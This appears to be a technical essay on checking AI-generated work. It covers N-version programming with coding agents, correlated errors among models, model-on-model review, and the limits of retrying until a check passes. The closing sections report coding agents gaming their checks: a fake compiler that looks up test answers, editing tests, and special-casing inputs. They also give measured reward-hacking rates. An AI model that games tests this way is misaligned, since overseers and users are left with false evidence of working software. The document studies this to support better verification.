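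The coincident-failure ratio is about 10 for the students' programs and 3.7 for the agents', but that doesn't mean the agents' programs were more independent. The worst agent program failed so often that its failures would coincide with others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected if failures were independent. Without it, about 30 would be expected, while the observed number stays at about 429. Among the Pascal programs alone, the ratio was 155.

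The totals reported by Ron and colleagues imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A majority vote among three programs fails on all of these inputs if at least two of the three are among those 18, which is true of 31% of the possible groups. These shared failures explain almost all the failures that remained after voting. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once in the million tests.

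Most of the improvement from 387 failures to 131 comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures and votes among the other 47 would average about 123, so voting removes 29% of the failures instead of 66%. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. That seems too generous, because more testing would also have removed the bad program. A program that fails on about 1% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000.

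Voting does protect a user against picking a bad program. The worst vote failed 419 times, and 68% of the votes never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. In this experiment, though, every program written with OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests also passed the full million. Any of those programs would have done better than the average vote, but a user would have needed the test results to know which tool to choose.

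### A shared mistake about circles

Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

The two circles can be very different. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't. The two circles are the same for a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, so the mistake is easy to miss in testing.

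The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the tools. 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs contained programs from different tools. Asking for Rust instead of Python changes how a program expresses the geometry, but a model can produce code for the wrong circle in either language.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is doubtful for the circle, because whether points fit inside a circle of a given radius is a clear question with one right answer. The errors there fit Eckhardt and Lee's account of a difficult input better than they fit an ambiguous specification. A smaller group of failures does involve ambiguity. Some programs from a Gemini model measured an angle from the other side, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the experiment's comparison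 routine. The same routine had earlier caused errors in the programs of the four students who compared cosines.

### Votes on 224 problems

One missile program can't show how much voting helps in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming contest problems, each in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem. A program or a vote counted as correct only if it passed them all.

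On average, reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. These figures need some caution, since Nogueira and colleagues report that only about 68% of the programs they kept passed every test. They calculated that votes of three achieved 0.43 of the gain that independence would have given, and votes of five achieved 0.44, so adding two more programs hardly changed the share.

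If all the programs came from the same model, the share fell to 0.27 for votes of three and 0.24 for votes of five. In votes of three, each of the twelve models gained more when its programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of its own. Using the same language throughout gave 0.37, and using the same style of prompt gave 0.41, so changing the model made the most difference. Some pairs of models did much better than average. Votes of five that combined programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.69 of the gain.

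A larger share of the possible gain doesn't necessarily mean a better result. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The vote improves on the average single program, which is a weak baseline. A developer who can find out which model is best may do better to use it alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, programs had to work out which values on a grid were connected, and 34 of them failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the 34 made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. So programs can fail different tests for the same reason, and a low overlap in their failures can make them look more independent than they are.

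The study left out the largest commercial models. It also used contest problems, which are unusually clear and have one correct behaviour each. Nogueira and colleagues think this clarity makes independence easier to achieve than in ordinary software, where programmers also have to interpret vague requirements.

### Disagreement as an error signal

Several programs are useful even without a vote, because a mismatch between them reveals an error whether or not anyone knows the right answer. Developers can run two programs on a huge number of random inputs and look only at the cases where the outputs differ. *Jas* (2026) recommends using several AI-assisted versions of a program in this way, and argues that this is now practical for a single developer.

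The circle mistake shows why running many tests matters. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but only about a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. Working out 10,000 right answers by hand would be impractical, but a computer can quickly compare two programs on that many inputs.

Comparing two programs also puts a lower limit on their error rate. If they disagree on a share *d* of inputs, their failure rates add up to at least *d*, so the average of the two is at least *d*/2. Ron and colleagues cite work by Valentin and colleagues that uses disagreement among model-written programs as a rough measure of error. Disagreement sets no upper limit, because two programs with identical faults never disagree.

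In the earlier example with the hard 2% of inputs, at least one of the two programs fails on 1.5% of all inputs. Exactly one fails on 1%, and both fail on 0.5%. On a yes-or-no question, two programs that both fail give the same wrong answer, so the comparison finds only two thirds of the inputs with an error. If the failures were independent, it would find 99.5% of them. When the answer is a number, two programs that fail for different reasons will usually give different wrong answers, so the comparison also catches many of the inputs where both fail.

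Looking for any disagreement among three programs catches more than letting them vote. Suppose a developer picks three of Ron and colleagues' 48 programs at random:

| How many of the three are among the 18 that share 419 failures | Share of groups | Result of a vote on those inputs | Result of a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | Right in nearly all groups | Agreement in nearly all groups |
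| One | 45% | Right in nearly all groups | Disagreement |
| Two | 27% | Wrong | Disagreement |
| Three | 5% | Wrong | Usually agreement on the wrong answer |

A vote is wrong in 31% of groups, but a comparison misses the error in at most about 5%. When two programs outvote a correct third, the vote throws away the only sign that something is wrong. With a comparison, somebody has to investigate each difference, including those in the 45% of groups where the vote would have been right.

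During development there is time for that, but a system in operation has to act at once. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can fly and land safely using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs disagree. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that some critical applications have no such safe state, so a failure counts as a failure even if the system detects it.

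Knight and Leveson also warn against treating agreement as proof. In two earlier experiments, the researchers assumed that an output was correct whenever both programs agreed, so they could not have noticed an error common to both. A survey that Knight and Leveson cite found common faults in about half of the European systems that used redundant software. Repeated comparison increases the proportion of remaining faults that are shared, because developers fix the faults that cause disagreements and leave the ones that all the programs have.

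Correct programs can disagree too. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, correct programs appeared to fail because they did the same arithmetic in a different order and rounded differently. Knight and Leveson gave all the students one comparison routine to prevent this, but the routine created the borderline cases with angles and cosines. Such a disagreement may show that the specification allows more than one reading, which is worth knowing before anyone uses the program. But writing more programs can't settle which reading the customer wanted.

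## One language model checking another

Separately written programs can only check tasks that somebody can turn into a program. A language model can attempt to check almost anything written in words, such as a contract summary or a software tutorial. The checker may be the same model that wrote the proposal or a more distant relative:

| Checker | What changes | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | The instruction, which now asks for a review | The weights, the training and the reasoning behind the answer |
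| Same model, fresh conversation | The checker no longer sees how the answer came about | The weights and the training |
| Many samples of one model, with a vote | The random choices in each answer | The weights, the training and usually the prompt |
| Another model from the same developer | The weights and often the size | Much of the training data and methods |
| Another developer's model | The weights and some of the data and methods | A lot of public text and similar training methods |

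All of these checkers normally read the same documents as the proposer, so choosing one lower in the table can only help with errors that arise in the model.

### The same model looks again

Within one conversation, models tend not to correct their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning could correct the errors in the user's message but failed to correct 64.5% of the same errors in their own text. For errors the models made themselves, rather than planted ones, the paper could show only that the models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8%.

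An obvious remedy is to start a fresh conversation for the review, which *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) proposed and reported to improve reviews. Song's later reanalysis of the data, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), left out one run of doubtful origin and found no significant difference. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, reviews in a fresh conversation got 28.6% and those in the same conversation got 27.1%.

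In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether its own answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were lenient in general or only with themselves. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Even after adjustment for checkers that accept too much and for errors that fool every checker, all six models accepted their own errors more readily than others' errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. For example, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1.5 to 1) would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3 and 93% at a ratio of 8.5.

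Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because the checker had no information about who wrote each answer. More likely, checking this kind of answer means solving the problem again, and the model makes the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again without seeing the wrong answers, the new answers matched or were compatible with the original errors in 79% of cases.

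Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They compared the two answers to find a visual detail that would decide between them, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A fresh run of the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

The five models tested had miss rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical images, so the 71% miss rate is a poor guide to other tasks.

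Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found the same ordering in text in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker raises the share of right answers, assuming that the proposer keeps trying until the checker accepts. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 90% of all proposals and 99.4% of the accepted ones were right, so the gain was 9.4 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a check by a model from another family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

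Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' work but worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check themselves while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 1% to 2% of those from older families. Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered.

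### Voting over samples of one model

Another way to reuse one model is to sample many answers to the same question and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. As with separately written programs, voting makes an error more likely when most answers share it. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a vote over 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

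*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most questions in a set of hard science problems. The researchers also tried two low-compute ways of using a few samples to decide which questions to vote on, but neither prevented the harm.

Reasoning can make agreement between samples more misleading. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and problem set beat a plain vote after correction for multiple comparisons.

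### How alike different models' errors are

Using a different model as the checker should help if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard that included 71 of them, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, models picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

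Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models pick the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models coincides with how often other models coincide on the same question. This comparison helps explain why models make the same errors, but when they do, a user who relies on their agreement gets the wrong answer whatever the cause.

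Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and designs differed. When one model marked another's answers using its own answers as the key, it counted their shared mistakes as correct, so weaker models got higher marks than they deserved.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure subtracts this chance agreement:

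similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With four options per question, two such models would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions by chance, and would pick the same wrong option on 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 0.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 81.3%. If the models agree on 88% of questions, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near tie between two options doesn't count as a firm choice.

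Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Nine models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged.

Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the chance term treats all questions as equally hard. Two models that find the same questions hard will therefore score above zero, as the covariance formula for separately written programs predicts. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Their data cover only multiple-choice questions and can't show what causes the similarity.

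Measurements on newer models give similar results. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Correlations were about as high between models from different developers as between models from the same developer. The average correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

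Mistakes in the reference answers could account for part of the 0.56 correlation. Suppose 3% of the reference answers were wrong, and two models each made real mistakes on an unrelated 5% of cases. Both would usually be marked wrong on that 3%, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested a panel of ten weaker judges and found that random mistakes in the reference answers had a small effect. But those judges made so many errors of their own that a few wrong reference answers could hardly matter.

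Results from other studies differ on how much it helps to use models from different developers or families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, found error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of outliers, and it made no clear difference whether the models came from the same family.

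### What agreement among several models is worth

A common formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* checkers into a number of "effective votes":

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

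When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The majority vote got 72.0% of all questions right, and the best single model got 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model clearly beat the vote. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

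The number of effective votes describes how much information the errors share. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. In the study of product descriptions, 21 judge set-ups counted as only about 2.6 effective votes, but their combined vote still did better than any of them alone.

*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated how a vote loses its value as errors align. Five checkers each gave the wrong verdict about 35% of the time. With independent errors, a vote of five raised accuracy from about 66% to 77%. The simulation then gradually increased the influence of a common cause on all five checkers, and the gain fell from 11 percentage points to zero when the errors were fully shared. If each checker was wrong 65% of the time, voting reduced accuracy from about 36% to 24%.

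Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how a larger group will behave. Consider two groups of three models, each answering four questions:

| Question | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | None |
| 2 | X | X and Y |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | Y and Z |

In both groups, every model gets two questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together exactly once, as often as expected if their errors were independent. But in group A, all three models are wrong on the same question, so a majority vote gets only that question wrong. In group B, all three are never wrong together, but a different pair is wrong on each of three questions, so a majority vote gets three wrong.

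A vote among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave, so Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails on the same question. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. For each question in a multiple-choice science test, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, the models tested in both formats all failed on 10. With many models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a panel look safer than it is.

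A vote can also discard a right answer that some models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

### A second reviewer and 150 planted errors

A checker reviewing a document has to notice that something is wrong, which is quite different from choosing among fixed options. Song studied this kind of review with 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all.

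Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh conversation, together found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant difference. All the reviewers had the same instructions and read only the finished work.

But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so it may have added more because it was a better reviewer, whether or not it had different blind spots. A fairer test compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces for which all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

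Because Claude wrote everything, the design can't separate the effect of the reviewer's ability from the effect of its being a different model from the writer. Song recommends varying the writer and the reviewer independently. If GPT-5.4 wrote half of the work, Claude should be the more useful second reviewer for that half if difference mattered, whereas GPT-5.4 should be more useful for both halves if ability mattered.

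The size of the gain is also uncertain. Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison pairs the round that found 56 with GPT-5.4. Across all the rounds, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the planted errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. A program matched comments to planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found, because many of Claude's reviews were in English.

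A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Of 1,995 comments by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models that matched no planted error, a keyword search classed 136 as false claims that a feature or tool doesn't exist. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better overall than Claude did, so using a cheap outside reviewer doesn't necessarily improve the checking.

### Choosing a checker by what it adds

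All this is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof, but a second checker can be useful without being independent. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors. They would have found about 96 if they had missed errors independently, so they tended to miss the same ones. GPT-5.4 still found 29 errors that Claude's review had missed.

How much a second checker adds depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong proposals, and a proposal passes only if both accept it. By the covariance formula, 4% of wrong proposals pass if the misses are uncorrelated, and 13% pass if the correlation between them is 0.56. Even with that correlation, the second checker catches about a third of the errors the first misses. Requiring both to accept also causes more false alarms, because either checker can reject a right answer.

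Even running the same checker several times can help, provided its mistakes are partly random. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini's answers to a mathematics problem after a user had pressed it to accept a wrong answer. Six copies of the same model voted on each answer, and if fewer than four approved, the model generated a new one. The share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In a second test, where a chatbot had to keep a password secret, the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%.

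Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises, as long as the checker approves some good answer more often than any bad one. They estimate that about 109 times the original cost would bring failures on the mathematics problem down to one in a trillion. That estimate comes from a small sample of responses, so there could still be a rare bad answer that the checker always approves. If one response in a thousand were like that, more votes could never bring the failure rate below about 0.1%.

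When the aim is to pick the best answer, using a better model may be simpler than adding a different one. Chen found that groups of three models with unequal ability did an average of 10 percentage points worse on hard questions than their best member. A varied group did better than repeated samples of the best model, by about 2.7 points, only when the models were about equally good. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) similarly found that a second model could improve a weaker model's answers, but found no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

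Hossain and colleagues also show that the most varied panel isn't always the most accurate. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was worth 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. But the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel's vote was right more often (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

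Hu and colleagues propose choosing each further checker by how much information its verdict would add to those already available, divided by its cost. Their method was slightly more accurate than five fixed checks per item and used 3.4 checks on average. The idea is sound, but their figures for pairs of real checkers call for caution. They list 43% disagreement for models from different families alongside a chance-corrected agreement of 0.74, and both can't be true of the same yes-or-no verdicts.

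Someone choosing a second checker needs proposals from the model they actually use, with trusted reference answers, and should measure:

- how many of the wrong proposals that the present check accepts the new checker would reject
- how many more right proposals it would reject
- what each check costs, including the time people spend on false alarms

Counting how often two checkers agree is only a rough first screen, because they may agree mostly by accepting nearly everything. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) recommends estimating error correlations separately for good and bad items.

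The most useful of these numbers, the share of missed errors that a new checker would catch, is the hardest to measure. Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong, and the present check misses 20% of those and rejects 2% of the right ones. Then about 2.2% of accepted proposals are wrong, and people would have to examine roughly 2,250 of them to find 50 missed errors. With only 10 missed errors, a new checker that caught five might have a true catch rate of anything from about 19% to 81%. A better present check leaves fewer errors to find, so it takes more work to learn whether another checker would add anything. A new version of either model can also make the measurement out of date.

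## When the check shares the misreading, or the answer is selected to pass it

A coding agent usually writes both a program and its tests, then repairs the program until every test passes. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the agent expects. If the agent has misread the request, it will expect the wrong result, and a program with the same mistake will pass even though the testing software works correctly.

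Suppose a shop asks an agent for a payment service that never charges a customer twice for the same purchase. The shop's app attaches a key to each purchase, and the service should ignore any later request with the same key. The agent assumes that repeats happen only within one login session, so the service deletes its stored keys when the session ends. The agent's test logs in, sends the same request twice and checks that there is only one charge, and the service passes. Then a customer's phone loses its connection halfway through a payment. The customer logs in again, repeats the request and pays twice. The agent could add a thousand tests with other amounts and other customers, and the service would still pass, because each test would repeat the request within one session.

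Sion and April distinguish consistency from correctness. When an agent writes both a program and its tests, both are based on its reading of the specification, so they can be consistent with each other even when both violate the specification. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of models that repair faulty programs, reports tests of this kind that passed on the model's own repair and failed on the developers' correct one.

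### What a separate tester should see

Sion and April propose having a second agent, the verifier, do the testing in two stages. First it gets the specification and the names it needs to call the program, but not the code, the builder's tests or the builder's reasons for its choices. It writes tests that nobody may change afterwards. Then it may read the code and add tests aimed at weak spots. When a test fails, the builder learns the input, what the program did and which requirement it broke, but never sees the test itself. This makes it harder for the builder to write code just to pass the test. A person approves a list of what the tests must show before the building starts, and decides at the end whether to release the program.

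Good evidence supports hiding the code from models that write tests for it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty pieces of real Java software. One piece should treat the text "abc" as equal to the same letters stored in a different type of object, but the faulty version reports that they differ. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring them to differ. On average, 3.8% of the tests written from faulty code required the faulty behaviour, and only 3.0% exposed it. When the models saw the corrected code, the figures were 0.5% and 8.5%.

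Nobody has the corrected code at that stage, so Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had each model describe what the code was supposed to do, then write tests from the description alone. The average model caught the fault in 73 of the 318 pieces of code, up from 45. When the faulty code stayed next to the description, the average was only 52.

The tester also needs a good statement of the task. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) compares tests written from a full specification with the same number written by the same tester from a short request. With the short request, the tester was also told to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. The full specification raised the share of correct final programs by 38 percentage points. Tests written from it rejected no programs that were already correct, while tests written from the short request rejected 33% of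 them because the tester had to guess the correct output.

This advantage comes partly from the experiment's design, since Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose short requests left out rules that the specification contained. On algorithmic problems with clear requests, the specification made no difference.

Sion and April tested their arrangement on three small services with 46 planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times, and the tests it wrote as builder caught 85.1% of the faults. The same model, starting fresh as the verifier and working through both stages, caught 95.4%. One planted fault tied the payment keys to the login session, as in the example above. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a second, similar one, while the verifier's tests caught them 6 times out of 10.

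GPT-5.5 as the verifier caught 85.1%, the same as the builder's own tests. In this experiment, starting fresh therefore helped more than using a different developer's model, but only one pair of models was tested, so this may not hold for others.

All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, including their handling of payment keys, and its tests were incomplete but not wrong. Because the builder never misread anything, the results don't show that a separate tester corrects misreadings. The experiment also left out the list that a person is supposed to approve.

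Only 0.7% of the two-stage verifier's tests wrongly rejected the reference program, but a single bad test is enough to block a release, so the full set blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. The original count was 14 because the researchers' own software ran some tests incorrectly. They found the fault after a builder objected to the results.

Keeping the tester away from the code prevents the builder's choices from influencing the tests, but an unclear request can still mislead both. If the shop's specification doesn't mention sessions, the verifier may make the same assumption as the builder. Ambiguous specifications had this effect in some of the N-version experiments, and a formal statement can also miss the intended meaning. A verifier that raises questions can help. In Sion and April's first stage, the verifier raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, such as whether an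 empty payment key is valid. But none of its questions covered whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which the specification also left open.

### Trying again until something passes

A wrong answer can also get through because the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something. Suppose 1% of an AI system's attempts at a hard task are right. The checker accepts every right answer and misses 2% of the wrong ones. In the earlier notation, the share of wrong attempts is *p* = 0.99, the miss rate is *m* = 0.02 and the false alarm rate is *f* = 0. On each attempt, the probabilities are

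right and accepted: *a* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) = 0.01

wrong and accepted: *b* = *pm* = 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198

If attempts are independent, the probability that the first acceptance comes on attempt *k* and is right is (1 − *a* − *b*)^(*k* − 1) × *a*. Adding this up over every *k* gives

share right among first accepted answers = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 0.01 / 0.0298 ≈ 34%

This share is the same as among answers accepted without retrying, but retrying lets a wrong answer through more often. With one attempt, a wrong answer gets through about 2% of the time, and the checker nearly always rejects. With up to 100 attempts, the system delivers a right answer 32% of the time, a wrong one 63% of the time and nothing 5% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves a more general version of this formula and calls *a* / (*a* + *b*) a ceiling, because no number of attempts can raise the success rate above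 it.

The ceiling depends heavily on how hard the task is. With the same checker:

| Share of attempts that are right | Average attempts until one passes | Share of first accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 98% |
| 10% | 8 | 85% |
| 1% | 34 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 5% |

To make 99% of the accepted answers right on the 1% task, the checker could miss only about one wrong answer in 10,000.

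In practice, a system faces tasks of mixed difficulty, which makes retrying look safer at first than it is. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 50% of attempts right, and the other half are impossible for the system. After one attempt at every task, 94% of the accepted answers are right. The system soon gets accepted answers to the easy tasks, but it keeps trying the impossible ones until the checker accepts a wrong answer. With unlimited attempts, only 49% of the accepted answers are right. An answer that first passes on the tenth attempt has less than a 5% chance of being right, so a user should know how many attempts came before it.

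Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this with programming exercises in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write 200 programs per exercise, used the standard tests as the checker, and judged correctness with a much larger set of tests. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. These models are old, but the argument doesn't depend on their age.

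As in the loan-covenant experiment, better models' errors were harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the standard tests for these exercises missed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

Selection can even discard honest work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build large programs while a search procedure kept the versions that passed the most visible tests. In one run, OpenAI's Codex wrote a real C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. Later in the same run, Codex used an existing compiler to work out the expected outputs of the visible tests and wrote a fake compiler that looked them up in a table. The search procedure chose the fake compiler, which passed 97% of the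 visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

### Training a model against the check

Developers often train coding models by having them attempt many tasks, rewarding the attempts that pass the tests, and adjusting the weights to make similar attempts more likely. In the example where 1% of attempts are right, about two out of three rewarded attempts would be wrong.

Suppose training only made the model imitate its accepted attempts. It would end up producing only answers that pass, a third of them right and two thirds wrong. The checker would be unchanged, but its miss rate on this model's wrong answers would have risen from 2% to 100%. Real training is more complicated, because a model can learn general skills from the right answers and general tricks from the wrong ones. One such trick is changing the tests, which works on almost any task where the agent can edit them.

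*SpecBench* cites two studies of this effect. In one, by Thaman, training with rewards raised the rate at which models exploited their tests from 0.6% to 13.9%. The other, *Countdown-Code* (2026), found that if just 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training contained cheating, the model cheated severely once it was trained with rewards.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways coding agents get past their tests. Some change the tests or the expected outputs, or write code that handles only the visible cases. Others choose what to submit by reasoning about how it will be graded. A developer who measured the checker's miss rate before training therefore has to measure it again afterwards, on answers from the trained model.

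### How often agents pass without doing the task

It is hard to tell from a pass alone whether an agent did the work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gets around this by altering tests to contradict the written task. For example, the task might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, with a test requiring it to report that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass only by breaking the specification, perhaps by adding a special case for 7. Although agents were instructed to stop and point out any faulty tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of the altered short exercises.

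Newer models have cheated less on similar tests but have not stopped. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a report by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the instructions discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

Agents have an unusually strong reason to cheat on these tasks because no honest solution can pass. *SpecBench* instead used 30 tasks that agents could solve honestly. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined them. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

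Most of that gap came from features that worked separately but not together, and deliberate tricks like the fake compiler were rare. *Countdown-Code* likewise warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones doesn't prove cheating. Whether the model cheated matters to someone who wants to know what it has learned, but a customer who relied on the visible tests has a broken program either way.

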